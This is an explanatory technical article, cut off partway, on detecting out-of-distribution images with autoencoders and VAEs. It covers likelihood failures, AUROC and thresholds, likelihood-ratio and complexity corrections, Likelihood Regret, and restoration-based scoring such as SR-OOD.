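# Detecting unfamiliar images by how well an autoencoder restores a degraded copy

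## Autoencoders, degraded copies and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning system comes from a different source than its training data. The familiar (in-distribution) images might be photographs of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD) ones photographs of house numbers. A detector scores each new image, and its operator flags the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Flagging matters because a network will usually produce an answer for any input. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give the example of a driving system trained on cars and pedestrians that then encounters a kangaroo. They list medical scans, factory inspection and satellite images as other uses.

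In the unsupervised version of the task, developers have only familiar images, with no category labels and no examples of unfamiliar images. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard result that the best possible score is the image's probability density under the unfamiliar source divided by its density under the familiar one. Familiar images alone give no information about the numerator, so every unsupervised detector relies on some assumption about unfamiliar images.

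To compute a restoration score, a researcher degrades each training image, for instance by shrinking it and enlarging it again, and trains a network to produce the original from the degraded copy. The researcher then degrades a new image in the same way and runs it through the network. The score measures how close the output comes to the original, often compared with how close the degraded copy already was. The method assumes that the network will improve familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. Zeng and Liu (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection by restoring lossy inputs with variational autoencoder*, expected this because the network would restore every image in the style of its training images, which would suit unfamiliar images less well.

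### Autoencoders and the variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder turns an image x into a short list of numbers, the code z, and the decoder turns z back into an image x′. Training adjusts both parts together to minimize the average reconstruction error, which is a distance between x and x′. *Autoencoders* (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020) gives the straight-line distance between their pixel values as the usual choice.

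Without some restriction, the encoder and decoder could simply copy their input, giving zero error without learning anything about the images. The most common remedy is a bottleneck, a code much smaller than the image. Zeng and Liu's network compresses small colour photographs from 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) to a code of 100. Even a bottleneck may not be enough. Bank and colleagues point out that an encoder and decoder with enough capacity could assign each training image an index number and reproduce the image from that number alone.

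Many anomaly detectors use the reconstruction error directly. Li and colleagues reason that an autoencoder trained only on medical scans of healthy anatomy should reproduce the healthy parts of a new scan accurately and a lesion badly. This reasoning is unreliable. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) warn in *DUO* that diffusion models, which recover clean images from noisy ones, may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, or better.

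A variant called the denoising autoencoder is trained to restore a clean image from a copy with added noise or some values erased. Copying the input no longer gives a perfect result, so the network has to use regularities in the training images to fill in what the damage removed. Restoration scores also rely on giving the network a damaged image and comparing its output with the original.

Zeng and Liu's network is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a design from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z | x), instead of one fixed code. Usually this is a Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. During training the computer draws a code at random from that distribution, and the decoder turns it into p(x | z), a probability for each possible image. The design also includes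 a fixed prior over codes, p(z), normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every number. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

ELBO(x) = E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

E is the average over codes drawn from q(z | x). ELBO is short for evidence lower bound, because the quantity can never exceed log p(x), the logarithm of the probability that the whole model assigns to the image. That probability, the image's likelihood, takes too much computation to calculate exactly.

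The reconstruction term, E[ log p(x | z) ], is high when the decoder gives the input image x a high probability. Zeng and Liu's decoder outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values of each colour channel of each pixel, so the term adds up the log-probabilities of the true values. For restoration, the encoder receives the degraded copy, but x is still the original image.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution for one image lies from the prior. For Gaussians, each number in the code contributes ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1). If μ is 0 and σ is 1, the contribution is zero, but the number is then random noise with the same distribution for every image, so it carries no information. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.1, the number is precise enough to help the decoder, but it adds about 3.8 to the divergence. Training therefore keeps a detail in the code only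 when the gain in reconstruction outweighs the added divergence.

A β-VAE shifts that balance by multiplying the KL term by a constant β. With β = 1 it is an ordinary VAE, and with β below 1 it behaves more like a plain autoencoder. With β = 10, the penalty for the informative number in the example rises from 3.8 to 38. Encoding much of the detail would then add more to the loss than it would remove by improving the reconstruction, so the detail is lost and the reconstructions turn blurry.

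Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, examined which details a code loses first when its capacity is limited. They trained a simplified model on white shapes against a black background and controlled the code's capacity directly, raising it from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.4 bits). At 3.1 nats the output was a blur in the right place. The correct size appeared by 7.3 nats, the correct shape by 15.4 and the correct rotation by 23.8, when the reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals. A code with little capacity thus keeps the information that gets the most pixels right, which for a small shape on an empty background is its position.

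### Four ways to degrade an image

Zeng and Liu tried four ways of making the degraded copy, or lossy input. Nearest-neighbour resizing with a scale factor of 4 keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block, then fills the block with that pixel's colour when the image is enlarged. A 32 × 32 image keeps 64 of its 1,024 pixels and becomes a coarse mosaic.

Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest original pixels, which gives a smooth blur without hard-edged blocks. Doubling a row of two pixels with brightness 0 and 100 gives 0, 0, 100, 100 with nearest-neighbour resizing and 0, 25, 75, 100 with bilinear resizing.

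Masking blanks out part of the image and leaves the rest exactly as it was. Zeng and Liu hid 75%.

The remaining method passes the image through a separate β-VAE (β = 10 in the tests) and uses its blurry reconstruction as the degraded copy. The detail a β-VAE discards depends on its training images, whereas resizing and masking follow a fixed rule.

### AUROC and the missing threshold

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images that the detector flags against the share of familiar images that it flags by mistake, at every possible score threshold. AUROC equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one, with a tie counting as half.

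Suppose a higher score means a more familiar image, and five familiar images score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3. Pairing each of them with each of five unfamiliar images gives 25 pairs.

| Unfamiliar set | Scores | Correctly ranked pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 21 of 25 | 0.84 |
| B | 12, 11, 10, 7, 4 | 6 of 25 | 0.24 |

The four wrong pairs in set A come from the image with score 7, which outranks three familiar images, and the image with score 4, which outranks one. Set B falls well below the 0.5 that guessing would give, because the detector rates most of its images as more familiar than the familiar images.

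Reversing the score would raise the AUROC for set B to 0.76 but lower it for set A to 0.16, and an operator without unfamiliar examples does not know which kind of set will appear. These numbers are invented, but the same problem occurs in real experiments. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained a VAE on photographs of animals and vehicles and used its likelihood as the score. The AUROC was 0.193 against photographs of house numbers and a perfect 1 against random noise.

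A deployed detector also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not provide. In the example, flagging every score below 4.5 catches four of the five images in set A and raises one false alarm, on the familiar image with score 3. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 removes the false alarm but catches only three of the images in set A. In set B, a threshold of 4.5 catches one image.

The false-alarm rate can be set using familiar images alone. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, suggest using a quantile of the training images' scores as the threshold, and Zeng and Liu mention setting it on a validation set of familiar images held back from training. A threshold that flags the least familiar-looking 5% of these images will raise a false alarm for about one familiar image in twenty, but the share of unfamiliar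 images that go undetected remains unknown.

That share can vary widely. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a detector based on a trained classifier's confidence, with its threshold set to give 5% false alarms on the familiar photographs. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images in one unfamiliar set (Tiny ImageNet), 11.4% in another (LSUN) and 50.9% in a third (SVHN). Yet the AUROC for the third set was 0.899, which would look respectable in most tables. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that even a perfect AUROC shows only that at least one threshold separates the two sets, not how wide the gap between them is.

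Many benchmarks, including *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), therefore also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs. This is closer to how a detector works in practice, but finding that threshold requires unfamiliar examples, which an unsupervised detector doesn't have.

### The image sets

Experiments in this field reuse a few public image sets. One set supplies the training images and counts as familiar, and each of the others is used in turn as the unfamiliar set. The table lists the sets roughly in order of visual complexity, starting with the simplest.

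| Image set | Contents | Visual complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Synthetic; all pixels in an image have the same value | Lowest |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale on black | Low |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing, greyscale on black | Low |
| SVHN | Colour photographs of house numbers | Below CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | High |
| CelebA | Colour photographs of celebrities' faces | High |
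| LSUN | Colour photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes | High |
| Noise | Synthetic; every pixel value is random | Highest |

Serrà and colleagues estimate an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression, such as the kind PNG uses. A Constant image shrinks to almost nothing because a single value describes all of it. A Noise image hardly shrinks because no pixel helps to predict any other. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images are near the simple end of this scale because they have large areas of black.

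To let one network process all of these images, Zeng and Liu resized them to 32 × 32 pixels. For a network trained on colour images, they stacked three copies of each greyscale image. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which is greyscale, they kept only the first colour channel of each colour photograph. They computed AUROC from 5,000 random images. A second group of tests used CelebA, at 128 × 128 pixels, as the familiar set.

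The synthetic sets differ slightly between papers. Xiao and colleagues drew a separate constant for each colour channel, so their Constant images are flat fields of colour, while Zeng and Liu describe a single value for all pixels. SVHN also needs some care when it is the familiar set. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) attributes misleading results on it to a distribution mismatch.

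Some pairs are also much harder than others. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, Xiao and colleagues found that none of the scores they compared did well on LSUN or CelebA, and they attributed this to textures that resemble those of CIFAR-10. An average AUROC over the whole list combines these pairs with much easier ones, such as photographs against pure noise.

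## From 2018: why likelihood and plain reconstruction error misjudge unfamiliar images

Before restoration scores, researchers relied on two simpler signals from a model trained on familiar images: the likelihood it gives a new image, and how well it can copy that image. Training raises the likelihood of familiar images, and because the probabilities of all possible images must add up to one, unfamiliar images should get lower likelihoods. Christopher Bishop proposed a detector based on this principle in 1994. Researchers also expected an unfamiliar image to lose a lot in the autoencoder's bottleneck, which would raise its reconstruction error.

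### House numbers more likely than the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the likelihood on three kinds of model: the VAE, PixelCNN and Glow. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities. Glow converts an image into a code of the same size through reversible steps, which lets researchers compute the image's likelihood exactly.

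They reported Glow's results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. Lower figures mean higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on the house numbers of SVHN, which it had not been trained on. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number was around 2^3300 times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph of an animal or vehicle.

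Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST also gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood, averaging 2.958 bits on clothing and 1.833 on MNIST digits. The VAE and PixelCNN misranked both pairs too, and Glow models trained on CelebA or on the large photograph collection ImageNet also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping early would not have helped either, because the gap was present throughout training.

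Swapping the sets removed the problem: a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues explained this by the spread of pixel values. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic curve around the average image and assumed that both sets have the same average. The difference in mean log-likelihood between an unfamiliar set q and the training set p* is then

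E_q[ log p(x) ] − E_p*[ log p(x) ] ≈ ½ Tr( H (Σ_q − Σ_p*) )

H is the curvature of log p at the average image, Σ is the covariance of the pixel values in each set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The curvature is negative at a peak. If the unfamiliar set has the smaller variance, the difference in variance is also negative, so the product is positive and the unfamiliar set gets the higher likelihood. The variances of the three colour channels, summed over pixel positions, were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

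The effect can be large even in a simple Gaussian model with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each of 3,072 values. Images drawn from this model have an average log-likelihood 1,536 nats below the peak (half a nat per value). Images with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 average only 1,244 nats below it, so they score 292 nats higher than the model's own samples, although hardly any of those samples would have so little variation.

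Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They tested this idea by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets. They acknowledge that their approximation is crude, and their calculation applies fully only to a restricted version of Glow. That version still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10.

### Comparing the likelihood with a second model

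The best possible score is a ratio whose numerator is the image's density under the unfamiliar source. Familiar images give no information about that density, so two corrections from 2019 use a substitute for it.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that a classifier had not been trained on. They found that a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C. The share of black pixels has a similar effect in images, and its correlation with the likelihood was 0.85 in their PixelCNN++ model (an improved PixelCNN) trained on Fashion-MNIST. Black background is easy to predict from the black pixels before it, and MNIST digits have a lot of it.

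Their remedy treats an image as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which holds the patterns specific to the familiar images. A second model, the background model, has the same design but trains on damaged copies of the familiar images, in which a random share of the pixels has other values. Shares of 10% to 20% usually worked well. The damage breaks up shapes but leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. The score is

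LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

where p is the ordinary model and p₀ the background model. The second step holds if both models predict the background equally well, so that its contribution cancels. A low score marks an image as unfamiliar. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.089 for the likelihood to 0.994, and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931.

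Ren and colleagues used other unfamiliar images to choose the amount of damage, with letters from the NotMNIST set in one experiment and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images in the other. They report that simulated unfamiliar data can also be used for this. Still, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out, users of the method must work out the background statistics of their data and train a model for them.

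Serrà and colleagues looked for a stand-in that needs no training. They suspected that likelihood mostly reflects how simple an image is, and tested this by averaging images of pure noise over blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, then 4 × 4 and so on up to the full 32 × 32, enlarging the result to its original size each time. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the images a higher likelihood at every step. Across all their image sets, images with smaller compressed files tended to have higher likelihoods, with a correlation below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST.

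Their score subtracts the file size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, L(x) is the size after lossless compression, and a higher S means a less familiar image. Suppose a photograph of a horse takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5.5 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.6. The likelihood alone ranks the house number as more familiar. S is −2.0 for the horse and −1.2 for the house number, so it correctly ranks the horse as more familiar. Compared with a general-purpose compressor, the model saves more bits on the kind of image it was trained on.

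This is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs L bits for an image implicitly gives it the probability 2^−L, so S compares the trained model with a model for images in general. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950, and against MNIST and Constant images from nearly 0 to 1. It rose less against sets similar in complexity to CIFAR-10, such as TinyImageNet (small, varied photographs), where it went from 0.663 to 0.716. Zeng and Liu later built a file-size correction into their restoration score.

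### Unfamiliar images that autoencoders copy well

Reconstruction error can also misjudge unfamiliar images. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on a single MNIST digit and tested them on all ten. One autoencoder, trained on zeros with a code of 16 numbers, reproduced some other digits with less error than at least 48% of the held-out zeros, so any threshold low enough to flag those digits would also flag those zeros.

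A decoder's possible outputs form a surface in the space of all images, and the training images occupy only part of it. Denouden and colleagues suggested that some unfamiliar images lie close to a part of the surface that has no training images. The autoencoder copies these images well, but their codes are far from those of the training images.

They therefore measured how unusual the code is. The Mahalanobis distance takes the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the training codes and computes, for a new code z,

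D_M(z) = √( (z − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (z − μ̂) )

This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. If the two numbers in a code are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of one unit is a distance of 1 in the first number and 10 in the second. The full score is a weighted sum of this distance and the reconstruction error. To put the two on the same scale, Denouden and colleagues divided each by its standard deviation on held-out familiar images.

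The combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits, at the code size that suited reconstruction error best. It helped more with larger codes. For the digit 2 with a code of 64 numbers, it raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.937, but for the digit 5 with a code of two numbers, it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802. These were easy conditions for the method, since one mean and one covariance had to describe only a single kind of digit.

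Xiao and colleagues showed that VAEs have the same weakness on more varied images. Their VAE trained on clothing reproduced MNIST digits recognisably, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced house numbers. They then tested the existing corrections on VAEs. The table gives the AUROC of each score, including their own, Likelihood Regret, for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Ratio to background model | File-size correction (PNG) | Mahalanobis distance of the code | Likelihood Regret |
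|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.994 | 0.027 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.279 | 0.875 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.632 | 0.624 | 0.527 | 0.691 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.714 |
| Constant | 0.258 | 0.470 | 1 | 0.431 | 0.974 |
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.983 | 0.994 |

The file-size correction works on simple images but fails almost completely on noise, which the plain likelihood had detected perfectly. Xiao and colleagues trace this to the narrow range of VAE likelihoods. Their VAE assigns noise only 1.86 more bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 photographs, while Glow assigns it 5.33 more. Subtracting the large file size of noise more than cancels the VAE's small gap. The problem with the ratio to a background model is that it depends on how precisely each model predicts single pixels, and a VAE's bottleneck smooths out that detail.

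### Likelihood Regret, and what it costs

Likelihood Regret uses the VAE's encoder in a new way. Training sets the encoder to choose good codes for the training images on average. For a new familiar image its choice should already be close to the best available. For an unfamiliar image a much better code may exist, and the score measures how much the likelihood improves when the computer searches for it:

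1. Run the test image through the trained VAE and estimate its log-likelihood, L_VAE.
2. Freeze the decoder. Starting from the trained encoder, adjust the encoder's weights by gradient steps that raise the ELBO of this one image.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder, L_OPT.
4. Subtract: LR(x) = L_OPT − L_VAE. A large value marks the image as unfamiliar.

The next image starts again from the original encoder. Adjusting only the mean and standard deviation of the code, and leaving the encoder's weights alone, did slightly worse in most of the tests.

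In a first test on 1,000 random images from each set, the AUROC rose from 0.165 for the likelihood to 0.999 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.161 to 0.876 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The fuller comparison gave 0.988 and 0.875. Xiao and colleagues also trained β-VAEs with β between 0.1 and 10, and on SVHN the AUROC stayed between 0.835 and 0.873.

Freezing the decoder is essential. When Xiao and colleagues let the optimisation change it as well, the AUROC dropped to 0.124 on MNIST and 0.195 on SVHN. A network with that much freedom can fit any single image, familiar or not. With the decoder fixed, the optimisation can change only the code.

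The search has to run separately for every image. Xiao and colleagues measured an average of just under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one of their likelihood estimates, and considered this acceptable. At that speed, scoring 10,000 images one after another takes up to 50 minutes. The file-size correction, by contrast, adds almost no time to computing the likelihood. Still, every score in the comparison except Likelihood Regret failed outright on at least one set, though LSUN and CelebA were hard for Likelihood Regret too.

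### Compressing the code as far as reconstruction allows

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for a fix in the training instead. He set out two conditions under which reconstruction error is a valid measure of unfamiliarity. The new image's code must lie in the region that the codes of familiar images occupy, and the decoder must turn any code from that region into a familiar image. An unfamiliar image whose code lies in the region is then reconstructed as a familiar one, so the error is large. If the code lies outside the region, the error may be small. For example, an autoencoder without constant offsets in its layers reproduces an all-black image exactly, whatever it was trained on.

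The code should therefore have as little unused room as possible. Zhou adds a penalty during training that confines the codes to a small, known region. When the region is smaller, the network needs more of it to reconstruct familiar images, and a code that falls outside is easier to recognise. But if the region is too small, the decoder can no longer reproduce familiar images and the second condition fails.

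Full images need a lot of room because of all their fine detail, so Zhou's autoencoder reconstructs something smaller: the features that a trained classifier computes just before it picks a category. This created a new difficulty. Classifiers tend to produce weaker features for images unlike their training data, and a short list of small numbers leaves little room for error. Zhou therefore divides the error by the size of the original features f:

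NL2(f, f̃) = ‖f − f̃‖ / ‖f‖

where f̃ is the reconstruction. If features of length 10 come back with an error of 2 and features of length 2 with an error of 1, the plain distance favours the second. The normalised errors are 0.2 and 0.5, and the order is reversed.

The effect was large in an experiment with CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 categories) as the familiar set and crops from LSUN as the unfamiliar one. An existing autoencoder method that reconstructs images had an AUROC of 0.700. Reconstructing features instead, with the plain distance, reduced it to 0.075, and normalising the distance raised it to 0.981. Zhou's complete method, which also splits the reconstruction into two steps and checks how confident the prediction is, reached 0.990.

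Part of this success comes from the classifier, which is trained on category labels, so the method is not unsupervised in the way VAEs and restoration scores are. It also depends on the classifier being very confident about familiar images. To achieve that, Zhou switched off weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting. One of his two classifiers then fell from 77% to 72% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and detection with it was less reliable.

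### Perfect copies far from the training data

A small code does not remove the problem by itself. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, revisited a proof for the simplest case, an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear. At its best setting, such a network projects every input onto a flat surface through the training data, the one spanned by the data's main directions of variation. If the columns of a matrix V hold those directions, the reconstruction of an input x is xVVᵀ. Now take any point on the surface, a = cVᵀ, where c is a code. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

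aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

and the error is exactly zero. The entries of c can be as large as one likes, so a can lie any distance from the training data.

Suppose an autoencoder is trained on the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and compresses each point to a single number. It projects every point onto the diagonal, so it reproduces (1000, 1000) perfectly but reconstructs (2, 3) as (2.5, 2.5). A detector based on reconstruction error would therefore flag (2, 3) as unfamiliar but not (1000, 1000), even though (2, 3) is much closer to the training data.

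Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the training data in some directions, these units stop switching on or off, and the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes found regions of nearly perfect reconstruction well outside their two-dimensional training data. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs, mostly avoided this, but with two clusters of training data they produced a band of low error between the clusters.

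For a test on images, they trained an autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of two numbers. They then searched the plane of possible codes for points with a low error and decoded one that lay away from the training codes. The image shared some strokes with the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any of the normal digits was 8.47.

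Bouman and Heskes constructed this image by searching for a failure, so it doesn't show how often natural images go undetected. The problem did not appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and in some cases a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. An autoencoder that performs well on the available tests may still have such a region. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one before relying on the detector.

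### Learned ranges that are too wide or too narrow

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes these failures in terms of the network's range, the set of all outputs it can produce. Familiar data often come in several groups, such as different digits. If two groups are represented as two lines crossing at a point in three-dimensional space, the ideal range is just those two lines, which the authors call the union. The plane containing both lines is the join, and the crossing point is the meet.

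If the network learns the whole plane, it can reproduce points between the lines that belong to neither group, and so miss anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. If the code is too small, the network may keep only what the groups have in common, in this case the crossing point. Familiar images then have large errors too and cause false alarms, which they call meet preference. A linear network cannot avoid both failures, since any linear map that preserves the two lines also preserves the plane. This picture is idealised, because distance to the range equals reconstruction error only if the network sends every input to the nearest point it can produce.

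Their experiments with the digits 4, 5 and 7 fit this explanation reasonably well. Enlarging the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, which suggests that the smaller code was too narrow. The autoencoder still reconstructed the digit 1 with a small error, as if it lay between the familiar groups.

To shrink a range that is too wide, Yamaç and colleagues train on damaged copies of familiar images. For an image s, a damaged copy s̃ and the network's output ŝ for that copy, they add the following loss to the ordinary reconstruction error:

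d(ŝ, s) + max( 0, α d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃) )

The distance d is usually the straight-line distance. The first term pulls the output towards the clean image, as in a denoising autoencoder. The second is positive when the output stays too close to the damaged copy, and α sets the required distance. With one CIFAR-10 category at a time treated as familiar, the average AUROC was 0.690 for a plain autoencoder, 0.693 with the first term added and 0.713 with both. These gains are small. The researchers also used a validation set that included unfamiliar images to choose when to stop training.

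They also tested whether reconstruction error can pick out degraded photographs. They took 200 sharp video frames, blurred them at five strengths and measured how closely each network reproduced its input, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and each increase of 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller.

| Network | PSNR, sharp frames | PSNR, strongest blur | AUROC, strongest blur |
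|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 63.04 dB | 62.72 dB | 0.572 |
| VAE | 27.59 dB | 37.01 dB | 0.035 |
| Autoencoder with the added loss | 43.42 dB | 30.51 dB | 0.999 |

The VAE copied the blurred frames much better than the sharp ones, with a squared error nearly nine times smaller. Its PSNR rose with each increase in blur, from 29.11 dB at the weakest to 37.01 dB at the strongest. A VAE loses fine detail, and blurred frames have little of it. The plain autoencoder failed for a different reason. Its code was three-quarters the size of the image, so it could copy almost anything. The good result in the last row is partly due to the training, which included artificial blur, though not the motion blur of the test frames.

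When random noise replaced blur, the VAE's error rose, as expected. On 24 photographs, its PSNR fell from 26.49 dB to 18.86 dB, and the AUROC was 0.998. A detector built on this VAE would flag nearly all the noisy photographs but accept nearly all the strongly blurred ones. Yamaç and colleagues used the ready-made VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion and did not train it on their own sharp photographs. The result is therefore better evidence of how detail affects reconstruction error than of how a VAE treats images from outside its training set.

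## May 2023: restoring shrunken or partly covered images instead of copying them

Most corrections for reconstruction error keep the task of copying an image and change the score or the code. In *SR-OOD*, Sun, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks to restore degraded images, and called the degradation "erosion". They compared copying with super-resolution, which restores shrunken images, and inpainting, which restores partly covered ones.

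### Why copying can be too easy

A network that returns every input unchanged computes the identity map, f(x) = x. Its reconstruction error is zero for an image of a horse, a house number or random noise. Training measures the error only on familiar images, so it doesn't rule out this solution.

Sun and colleagues argue that a network trained to copy its input can end up close to the identity map, so it should be trained on a task that the identity map cannot solve. If the input is a shrunken copy of the image, returning it unchanged leaves out the lost detail and gives a large error.

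You, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, had shown how the problem arises in a network with a single layer. The layer computes

y = xw + b

where w is a matrix of weights and b is a constant offset. The error is zero if w is the identity matrix and b is zero. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). No other choice of w and b reproduces all three exactly, and this one also reproduces (50, −7). If the training inputs all lay on one line, other perfect solutions would exist, including some that get points off the line wrong. So varied training data can make the identity map harder to avoid.

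Experiments that You and colleagues ran with larger networks are consistent with this. They trained three kinds of network on flawless products from 15 categories of MVTec-AD, a set of industrial inspection photographs, to reconstruct features computed by a pretrained vision network. Every ten passes through the data, they used AUROC to measure how well the reconstruction error distinguished defective products from flawless ones. The training error kept falling, but the AUROC peaked and then dropped sharply, and the networks began to reproduce the defects. When they trained one of the networks on a single category at a time, detection kept improving as the error fell.

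The drop was smallest for the transformer, a network built from attention layers. Such a layer makes each output a weighted average of the input features:

y = softmax( q xᵀ / √C ) x

x holds the features, C is the length of each feature, q is a list of learned vectors, and softmax turns the comparisons between q and x into weights that add up to one. To copy x, the layer must give nearly all the weight for each output to the matching input, which requires q to resemble x. Training fits q to flawless products, so q matches defects less well. A network's design can therefore discourage copying even when the task allows it. Without these learned vectors, the transformer's detection AUROC fell by 18.1 percentage points.

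Later work on industrial inspection describes the same problem. *BoRAD* (2026) argues that compression alone does not prevent it. Masking is now a standard remedy, according to *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026), a paper on software faults. Milder damage may not be enough, since *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) reports that adding noise to the features often does little to prevent copying in complex settings.

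### How SR-OOD trains and scores

Sun and colleagues restore the images with pixel2style2pixel, a network that Richardson, Alaluf and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Encoding in Style*. Like an autoencoder, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its decoder is StyleGAN2, an image generator that is already trained, so only the encoder needs training. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network, which means it learned to produce realistic images by training against a second network that learned to tell its images from real ones.

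The encoder's output is a set of "styles", lists of 512 numbers that control different layers of the generator. Richardson and colleagues' model for faces uses 18 styles. The first few set coarse structure, and the later ones set finer detail such as colour and texture. The generator receives nothing else from the encoder, so no pixels pass directly from input to output.

One training step works as follows:

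1. Take a familiar image x and pick an erosion at random from a family of similar ones. In Richardson and colleagues' own super-resolution training, the family consisted of shrinking by a factor of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, where 1 leaves the image as it was.
2. Run the eroded image through the encoder and the generator to get a restored image x̂.
3. Compare x̂ with the original and compute the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.8 · LPIPS(x, x̂).
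4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the loss.

The first part of the loss is the squared error between pixel values. The second, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares the images through a network trained to classify photographs. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes it, LPIPS passes both images through the classifier and takes the activations (the intermediate outputs) of several layers. It multiplies each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images' activations at every position, averages over positions and adds up the layers. The weights come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which fitted them to people's judgements of which images look alike.

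SR-OOD also uses style mixing, which replaces some of the encoder's styles with random ones. Many different originals can shrink to the same small image, and mixing produces several plausible restorations of it. For instance, when Richardson and colleagues turned sketches into faces, they took the first seven styles from the sketch and used random styles for the other eleven.

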